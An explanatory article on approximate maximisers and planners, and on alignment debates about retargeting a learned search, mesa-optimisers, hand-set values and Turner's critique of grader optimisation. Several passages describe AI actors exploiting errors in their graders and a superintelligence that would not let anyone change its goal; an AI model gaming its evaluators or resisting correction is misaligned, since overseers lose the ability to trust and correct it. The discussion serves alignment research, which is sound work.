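# Sorta-Argmax Decision Processes and the Connection Between a Learned Objective and a Planner

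## Ideal maximisers, approximate maximisers and the parts of a planner

A sorta-argmax decision process, more formally called an approximate maximiser, tends to pick options that score well without finding the one that scores best. "Argmax" is mathematical shorthand for the option at which a function reaches its highest value, and "sorta" indicates that a decision-maker with limited time only gets near it. Examples include a chess program that looks at some of the possible lines of play and chooses the most promising, and a robot that tries a few hundred movements in simulation before making one. An ideal maximiser always takes the best of all the options open to it.

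In many AI systems, the function that rates the options is itself a product of machine learning. The designers' true objective is what they want achieved, whether or not anyone has written it down. The planning program has no access to this objective, so it uses a scorer, a function trained to rate plans or outcomes roughly as the designers would. The program can fail in two ways. It may never try a good plan that the scorer would have rated highly (a search failure), or the scorer may rank a bad plan above a good one (a scoring failure). Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, disagree about the remedy. Some want to give a powerful general-purpose search the right objective. Others would build agents that do not maximise an evaluation at all, or planners that maximise less hard. Another group doubts that trained systems contain a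 separate objective that could be connected to a planner.

### Argmax and expected utility

Given a function that assigns a number to each option in a set, the max is the highest number and the argmax is the option with that number. If three restaurants have ratings of 3, 7 and 5, the max is 7 and the argmax is the second restaurant. If two options tie for first place, either will do. When the list is short, computing an argmax is simple, because you can go through every option and keep track of the best one so far.

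Most decisions have uncertain results, and the standard function to maximise is then expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average over its possible outcomes:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of an outcome o, P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does A, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The encyclopedia's example is a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should carry the umbrella. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4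 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for carrying it, so the walker should leave it. A scorer that puts outcomes in the right order can therefore still lead to bad decisions under uncertainty, because the differences between their utilities matter too.

### Why no physical agent computes the argmax over all plans

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general agent, is a pure example of an ideal maximiser. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far and gives more weight to those with shorter programs (a program of ℓ bits gets weight 2^−ℓ). It then takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts AIXI with physical agents. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments, but it is itself uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry out its calculation. The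 paper's more fundamental objection is that AIXI is outside its world, like a person playing a video game. A physical agent is part of the world it plans in and smaller than that world, so it cannot hold an exact model of it. It also takes only one action, so it has to construct for itself what the other actions would have led to.

The number of possible action sequences can make exact maximisation impractical even in a small world whose rules are known exactly. The survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) gives about 35 moves per position for chess, roughly 180 for Go, and 10^50 or more for the video game StarCraft. At 35 moves per position, chess has some 1.8 billion lines of play six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and nearly three quadrillion ten moves ahead.

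Russell and Subramanian turn this into a general argument in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Choosing an act takes computation and computation takes time, so an agent that maximises expected utility at every instant cannot exist outside trivial environments. A program that would eventually find the right chess move is little use if it takes 10^50 times too long. Having the program work out the ideal amount of thinking for each decision generally doesn't help either, because that calculation also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. They propose bounded optimality instead, which applies the argmax to the designer's choice of program rather than to the agent's choice of acts. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best in its environment, of all the programs its hardware can run.

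This is the right standard for judging a search that stops early, and an approximate maximiser need not be defective by it. But the standard does not assess the scorer. Russell and Subramanian take the measure of performance as given, so a program can make the best possible use of its hardware while optimising for the wrong thing.

### The parts of a planner

Here, a planner has four parts. Proposals are the candidate plans it considers. A world model predicts what each would lead to. A scorer rates the plans or their predicted outcomes, and a selection rule uses the ratings to choose one. For a robot crossing a room, the proposals might be 300 sequences of motor commands, the world model a simulator that traces the path each sequence would produce, the scorer a function that rewards progress and penalises collisions, and the selection rule "take the highest score". An ideal maximiser is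 the limiting case of a planner. It considers every possible plan, predicts outcomes as well as the evidence allows, scores with the true objective, and always takes the top option.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that search through possible lines of reasoning, divides a planner in much the same way. It separates the search mechanism, which covers both proposals and selection, from the estimation of reward or value and from the transition dynamics, which correspond to the world model. When the plan is a piece of text, the dynamics are almost trivial, since adding a given step of reasoning to a text always yields the same longer text. Much of the difficulty is then in the scoring. Some systems train a model to rate each intermediate step, others rate only finished answers, and some have the language model grade its own work. Wei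 and colleagues find that tree search works best where a reliable check exists, such as a numeric checker in mathematics or tests for a computer program. In those settings, reported gains are routinely 10 to 40% over a model that simply writes out its most likely continuation.

### Four methods that approximate argmax

Best-of-n is the simplest method. A generative model draws n candidate outputs, the scorer ranks them, and the system returns the top one. This is an exact argmax over a random sample of outputs. How close it comes to the argmax over all possible outputs depends on the model that supplies the sample. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the winner of n draws beats a single fresh draw, on the scorer's own ratings, at most n/(n+1) of the time. If no two outputs tie, each of the n+1 draws is equally likely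 to be the best, so the fresh one comes top once in n+1 times. They also bound how far the method moves the system's behaviour, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another. It is at most log(n) − (n−1)/n, or about 3.6 for a hundred draws and 5.9 for a thousand. Earlier papers had taken this expression for the exact value. Best-of-n can make no output more than n times as likely as it was, so even a brilliant plan that the model would write once in a million tries turns up in at most one of ten thousand best-of-100 runs.

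The cross-entropy method uses the results from each batch of samples to decide where to draw the next. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026) describe the usual version for robot control in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*. The planner samples sequences of actions from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, uses the world model to predict the cost of each, and keeps the few with the lowest predicted costs as an elite set. It then moves the centre of the distribution to the average of the elites and sets its width to their spread, with a minimum so that the search does not collapse to a point. After a few rounds it returns the lowest-cost sequence found in any of them. The robot executes only the first action, then plans again from wherever it ends up. In one of their experiments, each decision took four rounds of 256 candidates with 32 elites, so the planner evaluated 1,024 of the infinitely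 many possible sequences.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) samples plans in the same way but averages them instead of choosing the best one. In *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Ito, Honda and Wasa, 2026), the controller draws sequences around its previous plan, gives a sequence of cost J the weight exp(−J/λ), and adopts the weighted average as its new plan. *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) explains that a low temperature λ lets the best sample dominate, while a high one spreads the weight almost evenly. According to *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026), repeated rounds approach the true optimum only if the temperature falls to zero. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) notes that the cross-entropy method moves the centre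 of its distribution in the same way as MPPI, except that it averages its top samples without weights. Averaging can produce a plan that the scorer never rated. For example, if one good path passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, their average runs into the tree.

Ito and colleagues show that MPPI can miss the optimum even with infinitely many samples. They study linear systems with quadratic costs, where an exact solution exists for comparison. With a single control variable their result reduces to

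new plan = old plan + s/(1+s) × (exact optimum − old plan), where s = 2σ²m/λ

Here σ² is the variance of the samples and m measures how steeply the cost rises away from the optimum. The plan moves halfway to the optimum at each step when s is 1, and a tenth of the way when s is 1/9. If the steps are small, the controller loses control of a system that is unstable when left alone, such as a pole balancing on a cart. Wider sampling prevents this but is less efficient, because most of the samples get almost no weight.

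Monte Carlo tree search suits problems in which one choice leads to another, such as games. *Beyond Games* (2023) divides each round of the search into four phases. In selection, the program moves down the tree of moves it has already examined. In expansion it adds new positions at the edge, in evaluation it estimates their value, and in backpropagation it passes the result back up to every move on the path. A common selection rule, UCT, favours the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus that is large for moves the program has rarely tried. The program can stop at any time and play the move with the best average. This is an exact argmax over the few moves available now, but the averages are estimates based on a tiny part of the tree. Świechowski and colleagues note that more rounds make this move more likely to be the best one. Some versions choose the final move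 partly at random. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes how MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game, chooses a move with a probability that depends on how often the search visited it. A temperature parameter controls the randomness and declines during training.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three plans, and the scorer is roughly right about two of them.

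| Plan | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| C | −50 | 12 |

The argmax of true value is A, worth 10, while the argmax of the score is C, worth −50. Suppose an approximate maximiser draws two of the three plans at random and picks the one with the higher score. It picks A if it draws A and B, and C otherwise. Each pair is equally likely, so it picks C two times in three, and its average result is (10 − 50 − 50)/3 = −30.

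The weaker search does better than the perfect one by 20 points, but picking a plan at random would do better than either, averaging about −11. If every score equalled the plan's true value, the exact maximiser would do better, getting 10 while the two-plan planner averaged 9.3. Incomplete search therefore does slightly worse when the scorer is accurate, but gives some protection when it is not. The protection is greater when misjudged plans are rarer. If C were placed among 99 harmless plans, a planner that looked at two of the hundred would consider C one time in fifty, while an exact maximiser of the score would still choose it every time. Plan C is an extreme case of what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the best estimate to be one whose estimate is too high.

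### What separates an approximate maximiser from an ideal one

Each part of a planner can open a gap of its own:

- Untried options: a planner that sees only B and C cannot choose A, however good its scorer.
- Wrong predictions: the world model may forecast a pleasant outcome for C, which the scorer then rates correctly at 12, although C will in fact lead somewhere else.
- Wrong scores: the world model may predict C's outcome exactly, and the scorer may still rate that outcome at 12.
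- A randomised choice: a planner that sees all three plans and picks each with a probability proportional to exp(score/2) takes C about 74% of the time, A 16% and B 10%.

Wrong predictions and wrong scores are hard to tell apart from outside, since both put a bad plan at the top of the list. Cai and colleagues group them as ranking error and contrast them with search error, where the search misses a plan that the planner's own model would have given a lower cost than the chosen one. A planner can reduce search error by itself, but it needs information from the world to correct a ranking error.

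The gaps also interact, because a scoring failure early in a search can cause a search failure later. In the cross-entropy method, the scores decide where the next proposals come from, so a plan that the model overrates pulls the search towards similar plans and away from good ones. Cai and colleagues tested this with two simulated bodies, a walker and a running cheetah. They started two searches from the same 256 candidates. One search built its next proposals from the 32 candidates that the model ranked best, and the other used the 32 that did best when the researchers ran them in the simulator. Both searches then relied on the same flawed model, but the one with the corrected first round ended with a better plan, on average, in all 12 pairings of task and trained model. A real planner couldn't use this correction, because it would have to execute every candidate before choosing one.

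Proposals can also hide the faults of the other parts. MuZero has a learned policy prior, a network that suggests which moves to consider, and *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) compares MuZero's planning with and without it. Without the prior, planning with the learned model generally fell further behind planning with the true rules of the game. The paper suggests that the prior may keep the search away from places where the learned model is inaccurate. If that is right, a planner may look sound only because it never considers the plans on which its model or scorer would fail.

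### Selection and control

The argmax picture assumes that the agent can inspect a list of options before committing to one. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that the word "optimiser" covers two kinds of process, selection and control, and that only selection fits this picture. A selection process can try any option, gets direct feedback on how good it is, and is judged only on its final output. One example is an algorithm that adjusts a design thousands of times and returns the best version. A control process acts only once, as when a heat-seeking missile flies a single path. Each correction the missile makes changes which corrections are possible later, and the paths it does not fly exist only as counterfactuals.

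A chess program is both a selector and a controller. It must play one game well, and it does so by searching through many lines of play before each move. Demski regards search inside a controller as the best known way to build a powerful one, and he compares the difference between selectors and controllers to the difference between a map and its territory. A planner's quality as a selector depends on how good its plans are according to its own model, while its quality as a controller depends on what happens when it acts. The planner that chose C in the example made no mistake as a selector but lost 50 points as a controller.

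There is a scale between the extremes, set by how much effort it takes to evaluate an option. When evaluation takes no effort, a program can check every option and return the argmax. As evaluation takes more effort, the program has to choose carefully what to evaluate, and each choice matters, so the search itself becomes a control problem. If evaluation is impossible, the program gets only one attempt. Most approximate maximisers fall somewhere in the middle. Demski does not claim to have a sharp definition. Perfect feedback can't define selection, because many search algorithms use noisy estimates, and natural selection seems to him a clear case of selection even though it happens in the real world, where every outcome counts. He is unsure whether he has described two kinds of system or two ways of analysing the same one.

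Demski's essay responds to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, so it is a product of optimisation and not an optimiser. The process that trains a neural network is an optimiser, since it searches through possible settings of the network for ones that do well on the training objective. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective of that search is its mesa-objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective directly. Training favours whatever inner objective produces good results on the training tasks, and that objective may differ from the training objective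 in other situations. A network can also do well without any inner search, by answering from a function it learned in advance (amortised optimisation), and then it has no mesa-objective. Demski points out that the definition covers selection but not control. It therefore excludes systems such as plants, which achieve complicated ends in complicated surroundings with no apparent target represented inside them. He thinks a trained system of that kind could be badly misaligned without ever planning to be.

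## The view that a general search should be given the right objective

In the example of the three plans, the exact maximiser needed only correct scores to choose well. Some alignment researchers see the whole alignment problem this way. They expect powerful search to arrive in any case, and think the task is to give it the right goal. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has long held that most of the problem is pointing powerful cognition at any goal at all, and that choosing the goal is the smaller part.

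One exercise he cites is the diamond maximiser, an imagined AI whose only aim is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define, so the exercise separates the problem of getting a mind to pursue one specified thing from disputes about human values. People often answer with training schemes that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some situations. Soares thinks such schemes reveal little about how to build a mind that cleanly pursues one objective.

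Soares rejects the view, which some readers attributed to him, that every practical AI will contain a "goal slot", a single place that holds its objective, and that designers need only put the right objective there. He expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of makeshift parts with no separate goal, whose eventual behaviour depends on how they resolve their inner conflicts as they reflect on themselves. In an example from the discussion of his post, an AI sets out to make watery-looking stuff and then learns that hydrogen has more than one isotope. One part of the AI might try to make ordinary water and another heavy water, each undoing the other's work, or the AI might settle on heavy water alone. Soares thinks that giving an AI even a rough goal slot that stays stable under this kind of reflection would take a mastery of cognition that designers are very unlikely to reach unless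 they deliberately look for designs they can understand and aim. He expects a full superintelligence to have settled on some particular goal, but by then it would not let anyone change that goal.

### Retargeting the search

The alignment researcher John Wentworth is more hopeful about what ordinary training will produce. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) starts from a pattern in other people's proposals that someone else pointed out to him. People describe a complicated training scheme, then add that it would work much better with good interpretability tools, which read a network's internal workings. He argues that with tools that good, designers could skip the scheme and set the goal directly. He calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search", and it rests on two assumptions.

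One assumption is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world favours certain concepts, so that very different minds will arrive at them. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's latest yearly account of his research, illustrates this with a box of gas. Collisions between molecules magnify any uncertainty about their motion until only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, help predict what the gas will do. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all use these quantities. If something similar is true of "what the user intends", a capable AI will have an internal concept of it. The other assumption is that Hubinger and colleagues' argument for mesa-optimisers is correct, and that the trained system develops a general-purpose search.

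Given both, the designers would proceed as follows:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target, which might be human values, the user's intention, or corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction).
2. Find the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

Only the objective changes, while the world model and the methods for finding plans stay as they were. Wentworth expects the details to be messier. Finding the concept will probably be more like writing a description in the AI's internal language than picking an item from a list. He guesses that the user's intention will be easier to express in that language than human values. Designers would also have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, so that a misaligned AI does not appear before they can change its objective.

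Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, choosing an objective that captures what people want, from inner alignment, getting the trained system to pursue that objective. Retargeting is appealing because it would eliminate the inner alignment problem by having designers write the system's objective themselves, though it would leave outer alignment unsolved. Wentworth complains that rival schemes tend to move the hard part from one black box to another. He does not think his own plan is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would be fatal, but he recommends it as a baseline because its failure modes are mostly easy to see.

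He also has a fallback argument in case the assumptions fail. If AIs lack human-like concepts, interpretability may not work, and the rival schemes would also work less well. If AIs lack a general search, they may not be very dangerous. This second point is weaker than the first, because Demski's argument about control processes suggests that an AI without explicit search could still be dangerous.

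### Why training might produce a general search

Many readers of the proposal pictured search as generating complete plans at random and throwing away the bad ones, which is so inefficient that training would be unlikely to produce it. Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) replies that people plan in steps, each of which eliminates a large class of plans without examining any of them in full. For example, suppose someone with a tight calendar is planning a trip to the grocery store. They find a free hour first and leave the choice of shop until later, since there are shops everywhere. Then they remember that frozen food has to go straight home, which rules out most of the day.

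Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It accepts a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It need not solve every problem. It also covers only planning, so an agent needs separate abilities to gather information and carry out plans. As evidence that general-purpose search exists, Wentworth cites the range of jobs people can do on request. Within a couple of years, for example, one man's job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and getting books to other countries by Christmas.

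His argument for expecting general search in trained networks begins with subgoals. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for a route to San Francisco or Sacramento on the way. A search that accepts any start and end point can call itself on these smaller problems, while one permanently set to Seattle would need separate machinery for each leg. Breaking problems into parts is useful almost everywhere, so a search that can take new goals is useful even to a system with only one final goal.

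Efficient search also needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look. Wentworth argues that these need not tie a search to one kind of task, because a planner can generate them for each problem by relaxation: it ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a rough guide to which passages to try first, wherever the exit is. Wentworth thinks heuristics typically depend heavily on the environment but only slightly on the goal. For example, a person short of time should look for a free slot first whether they are planning a holiday or a meeting. A planner can also store solutions to common subproblems and reuse them for different goals.

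The last step is that training is more likely to find a solution that uses fewer parameters. Such a solution leaves more parameters free to vary, so more of the network's possible settings implement it. If the training tasks are varied enough, one general search with a few general ways of making heuristics uses fewer parameters than a separate solution for every task.

This argument is about size, but a network also has limited computation for each decision. A general search takes up less space than a table of memorised answers but is slower. Wentworth's tricks narrow this gap in speed but may not close it, and much of the disagreement with his critics is about whether they do.

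### A system that calls A* and a system that is A*

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that retargeting was an interesting baseline but preferred the complicated schemes for two reasons. They do not need the model to contain a retargetable search, and he thought it probably would not contain one. They also still work to some extent with poor interpretability tools. In debate, for example, two AIs criticise each other's answers before a judge, and a debater that can point only to a few active neurons might still show that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting cannot use such partial information. Wentworth agreed that the choice depended on these two points.

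When pressed on why he doubted the search, Shah said that it was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments in its favour. He added that a model that can perform 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in whatever came up with those plans, and changing the test that chooses among them may not help much.

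The two then argued about A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route. For each place it has reached, A* adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, then continues from the place with the lowest total. Suppose it has reached junction A, 2 km from the start and about 5 km from the destination, and junction B, 3 km from the start and about 3 km from the destination. The totals are 7 and 6, so it continues from B. Suppose the destination then changes to a village 1 km from A and 6 km from B. If the program estimates distances by drawing a straight line to the current destination, the totals become 3 and 9, and it continues from A. If it has instead learned a table of distances to the old destination, the totals stay at 7 and 6, and it still continues from B. It would eventually find the village on a small map, but in a search too large to finish it might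 never get there, and that search failure would be caused by the retargeting itself.

Shah thought that powerful systems would have something like the table, because good heuristics are very specific to the setting and the goal. Wentworth thought they would have something like the straight line. Shah described two designs to find out what Wentworth had in mind.

In one, the AI is an A* search. Its network contains a map of possible states of the world, a set of high-level actions, a way to predict the result of each action, and a goal. It plans by running A* from the current state, then takes the first action of the plan. This system has a clear mesa-objective that could be replaced. But it always pursues the same goal, so Shah saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts that serve only that goal.

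In the other design, the AI calls A* as a subroutine. Another part of the system chooses a useful subgoal and turns it into a search problem with suitable heuristics. The subroutine is general, since it constantly gets new targets. But retargeting it once would achieve little, because the rest of the system would soon give it another target. We would need to align the part that chooses the subgoals, which may not be a search.

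Wentworth said that he had roughly the subroutine in mind, except that the search would generate its own heuristics, or take them from a general library, and would set many of the subgoals by calling itself on smaller problems. He said the designers should change only the outermost call, which starts the whole process, and leave the inner calls alone. Shah conceded that a trained system could have this structure and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be more closely adapted to the tasks they were trained on, with search in a minor role.

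The outermost call answers the objection that a new target would not last, but it leaves another of Shah's questions open. If a fixed goal at the top does no harm to the system's abilities, why would training not have already fixed reward as that goal and built the rest of the system around it? The usefulness of subgoals explains why the inner calls have to accept new goals, but it does not explain why training would keep the top goal separate from everything else, in a form that designers could find and replace.

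### Heuristics for winning at chess

Another participant in that discussion gave the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Its search procedure could in principle pursue any goal, but much of its strength comes from heuristics that estimate whether a move will help to win. If the goal were instead to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, those heuristics would no longer apply, and someone would have to compute new tables of solved endgames. That goal is trivial if taken literally, since no player ever has more than the eight pawns they start with, but the same problem would arise if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible until the end. MuZero's policy prior has the same limitation, because a network that has learned to suggest winning moves will go on suggesting them after the goal changes.

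The critic argued more generally that specialised heuristics tend to multiply the speed of a search, as a good sorting algorithm is vastly faster than shuffling a list at random until it is in order. Learning equally good heuristics for a new goal might take a whole new training process. In that case, he concluded, an AI retargeted at human values would lose to AIs still pursuing the goals they were trained on, even if the retargeting had worked perfectly.

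Wentworth largely accepted this for specialised systems but replied that such systems would not be the general AIs that pose most of the danger. A general AI has to cope with tasks outside its training, so its methods cannot all be tied to one goal. The critic answered that a general AI need not be equally good at everything. People are general problem-solvers, yet they are much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go. They also do much of their work by building specialised tools, and a general AI would presumably do the same. It could easily train tools to increase anything measurable, but it might know no better than its designers how to train one to serve human values.

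Another commenter thought that a loss of efficiency was tolerable, because designers who can retarget one AI can probably retarget all the important ones, and these would then pursue human values clumsily but well enough. So the chess objection shows that retargeting would make a system less efficient, not that it is impossible. The loss depends on how much of the system's skill is specific to its old goal, and Wentworth's arguments do not establish how large it would be. Being able to read the search's target would have some value even if nobody could change it, because designers who saw the wrong goal forming could restart training with different settings.

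### A ten-minute task and a lifelong goal

At the end of 2025, Wentworth's *The Plan* still described the aim as finding a good target among an AI's internal concepts and retargeting the search, though as a typical example of a range of possible plans. Nearly all of his current work concerns the assumption about natural concepts. He reports progress on working out which information about a physical system is worth keeping, but says the question of how networks represent the structure of their environment is still wide open. Step 1 of the plan therefore still lacks the theory he thinks it needs.

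The comments on that update, from early 2026, showed that the word "retargetable" is ambiguous. One critic granted that people have a retargetable search in a modest sense. Someone can decide to work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, and with enough neuroscience it might be possible to trigger that decision from outside. But afterwards the person's habits, principles, friendships and other interests guide them again, and the critic saw no place among these where anyone could write in an ultimate goal. Even if all capable minds can be retargeted for ten minutes, it does not follow that they can be retargeted for life, which the plan requires.

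A defender replied that when he imagines having quite different goals, he can plan for them almost as well as for his real ones. He concluded that his ability to plan must be largely independent of what he wants, at least over short periods. An edit that started this kind of hypothetical reasoning and kept it going would already direct a great deal of general planning ability at a chosen target. He offered this as an aid to intuition, not as a method for use on a superintelligence.

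The critic then imagined a clever person alone on an island for 50 years, with plenty of supplies and an edit that is supposed to keep them working on one hard problem in number theory. To make progress, they must be free to wonder which questions are worth asking, and a person with that freedom will sooner or later wonder why they are working on this problem at all. An edit that stopped them from questioning the project would probably also damage their ability to choose good questions within it. False memories of a promised reward might keep them going, but the memories would have to include a convincing arrangement for checking the work and paying for it. Anyone who could design that arrangement could set it up in reality, without needing false memories. After several hours of thought, the critic became slightly more optimistic about well-defined research problems, especially if the editors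 could intervene repeatedly and accept a large loss of efficiency, but he remained doubtful about human values.

This is close to what Soares meant by a goal that stays stable under reflection. Wentworth agreed in 2022 that a retargeted person would be quite different from a human, because people mostly act from habit and rarely use their general search. But the island example suggests a problem besides habit, because the open-ended thinking that makes a mind good at research also gives it chances to reconsider its goal.

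### Setting values by hand

In Steven Byrnes's version of the plan, programmers write the search themselves, so it does not have to emerge in training. *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (Byrnes, 2020) contrasts this design with the mesa-optimisers of Hubinger and colleagues, whose inner search nobody wrote. A steered optimiser has a hand-written inner part that learns about the world, plans and acts, and an outer part that monitors it and sends it signals that shape its goals. It may need only one long run of learning. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this, with evolved circuits using rewards to steer the neocortex. For example, someone who tastes a new food and loves it acquires a new goal on the spot.

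Byrnes explains why programmers who write the planner probably can't write the goal into it too. The system builds its model of the world from experience, by finding patterns in its inputs and then patterns in those patterns. At the start it has no concept of a paperclip, so a goal about paperclips in the source code would have nothing to refer to. The designers have to wait until the concept forms and then attach the goal to it. They could do this with rewards, with a channel for spoken commands, or by using interpretability tools to edit the goals directly.

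Byrnes later developed direct editing into a plan for agents with an explicit value function, a learned component that rates each thought or plan as it occurs to the agent. In a simplified model, a thought combines several concepts, and its value is a weighted average of theirs:

V(thought) = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value of a concept and wᵢ is its weight in the thought. His example is a person who comes to adore the moon. If "the moon" has a value of 10 and a weight of one half in the thought of a moon poster, and the other concepts in that thought have a value of 0, the thought has a value of 5. Moon posters and moon voyages become attractive, and the thought of a villain blowing up the moon becomes repellent because the moon is present in it and then gone. The designers of an AI would deliberately do the same thing. They would find the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept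 such as "human flourishing", give it a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

This design has something like a goal slot by construction, which removes Shah's main doubt. But Byrnes thinks that a realistic agent would also need to place some value directly on useful habits and intermediate steps, because an agent that valued only human flourishing would have to work out from first principles, every time, why it should recharge its battery. The code would make no basic distinction between these added values and the original goal, so an agent that reflected on its life might come to prefer one of them. Byrnes hopes that human flourishing would keep a much higher value than anything derived from it, but does not claim to know. The designers must also make the edit after the agent has learned the concept and before it can resist, and they must be sure that the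 concept in the model refers to what they intended.

His confidence has since declined. Byrnes (2025), in *My AGI safety research*, names this as one of his two general ideas for solving the problem and says both have severe issues that may or may not be solvable. He particularly dislikes how hand-set values fit with an agent that never stops learning, because the designers choose the values at one moment and must hope they still point to something good much later, when the agent has new concepts and options nobody had considered. He is also uneasy that an agent with such motives would be unlike any that has ever existed. His other idea is to work on the reward function from which the agent's desires develop, drawing on the drives that make some people kind. He has come to see the two ideas as points on one spectrum.

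Byrnes's *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, a revision of his main series of essays, adds a warning about interpretability, which any such editing depends on. Some of what an agent learns may be impossible to explain, like the thousands of unspoken tricks of a charming salesman. Even if people could understand any single entry in the agent's world model by studying it carefully, there would be millions of entries. The agent would also keep changing as it ran, so its designers would have to pause it repeatedly to look again, and a less careful competitor would not pause. Byrnes still accepts interpretability as one part of a plan, but he now gives priority to research on how to design reward functions.

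## The view that agents should not be built to maximise an evaluation

Retargeting and hand-set values both leave a planner searching for whatever rates highest on some inner measure. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks this is the wrong way to build an agent, whatever the measure is. In essays from 2022, one written with Garrett Baker, he argues that a powerful search for the highest rating will find mistakes in the measure. Researchers usually respond by looking for a measure without mistakes. Turner thinks nobody will build one, and that only agents designed this way need one.

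### An actor and a grader

Turner's target is a design with two parts. An actor proposes plans, and a grader (his word for the scorer) rates them. Suppose the designers want diamonds. They make a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, then train the actor to find the plans with the highest grades. A good grader would solve outer alignment, and an actor that faithfully pursues its grades would solve inner alignment. Turner calls this grader optimisation. His argument against it runs as follows:

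1. If the training works, the actor wants high grades. Diamonds matter to it only as a way of getting them.
2. The grader makes errors, and some plans get high grades because of them.
3. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. In a world as rich as the real one, some plans will almost certainly earn more through the grader's errors than any honest plan can earn by making diamonds.
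4. A capable actor that searches widely will find those plans and prefer them.

According to this argument, a more capable actor makes the result worse. A plain argmax over all plans has the same fault even if no part of the system has high grades as its goal, because it returns the plan with the highest grade regardless of why the grade is high.

Turner considers several graders for the diamond task. One is a group of enhanced humans who think about each plan for 5,000 years and then write down a number. Some possible sequence of actions will impair the judgement of everyone who studies it, so that they stop early and write down an enormous number. Another grader is a formula that counts the diamond crystals that will exist in a century. The highest-scoring plan might produce diamonds that exist only at that moment, or exploit an error in the world model's forecast. If the grader is a learned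 concept of diamond, the search will find objects that activate the concept more strongly than diamonds do.

All of this can happen without the actor tampering with a physical machine, since the grade could be the answer to a hypothetical question, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan. Turner does not object to feedback during training. Rewarding a system whenever it touches a diamond changes how it thinks, but does not necessarily make it want the reward.

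Wei Dai, a critic of the argument, said that if he were the grader, he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers. If he still felt unsure, he would return an error code without looking at the plan. Turner answered that anything short of a perfectly robust procedure would still get hacked. Turner's answer seems too strong, since a grader that can refuse needs to be right only about the plans it accepts. But the grader has to decide to refuse before the plan affects it, and a grader that refuses most plans is little help with problems its designers can't solve.

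Turner allows some exceptions. An agent cannot exploit a rule that gives 1 to a single prescribed sequence of actions and 0 to everything else, and a small set of possible actions leaves little to exploit. His claim is about agents that must find plans people could not have specified themselves. For those, he is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Both figures are subjective estimates. He thinks the common hope that checking a plan will be easier than producing it fails when the producer knows how the checker works and is trying to mislead it.

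### Why the problem might lie in the design

Turner points out that robust graders do not seem any easier to write for simple goals. If the complexity of human values were the obstacle, it should be possible to write a robust grader for petting dogs, planting flowers or moving one strawberry. He knows of none that would withstand a superintelligent actor. He infers that the difficulty comes from grader optimisation itself, whatever the goal, and that other designs might avoid it.

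The same observation fits Soares's view that most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at any goal at all. To decide between the two views, someone would have to describe an agent that reliably makes diamonds without a robust grader.

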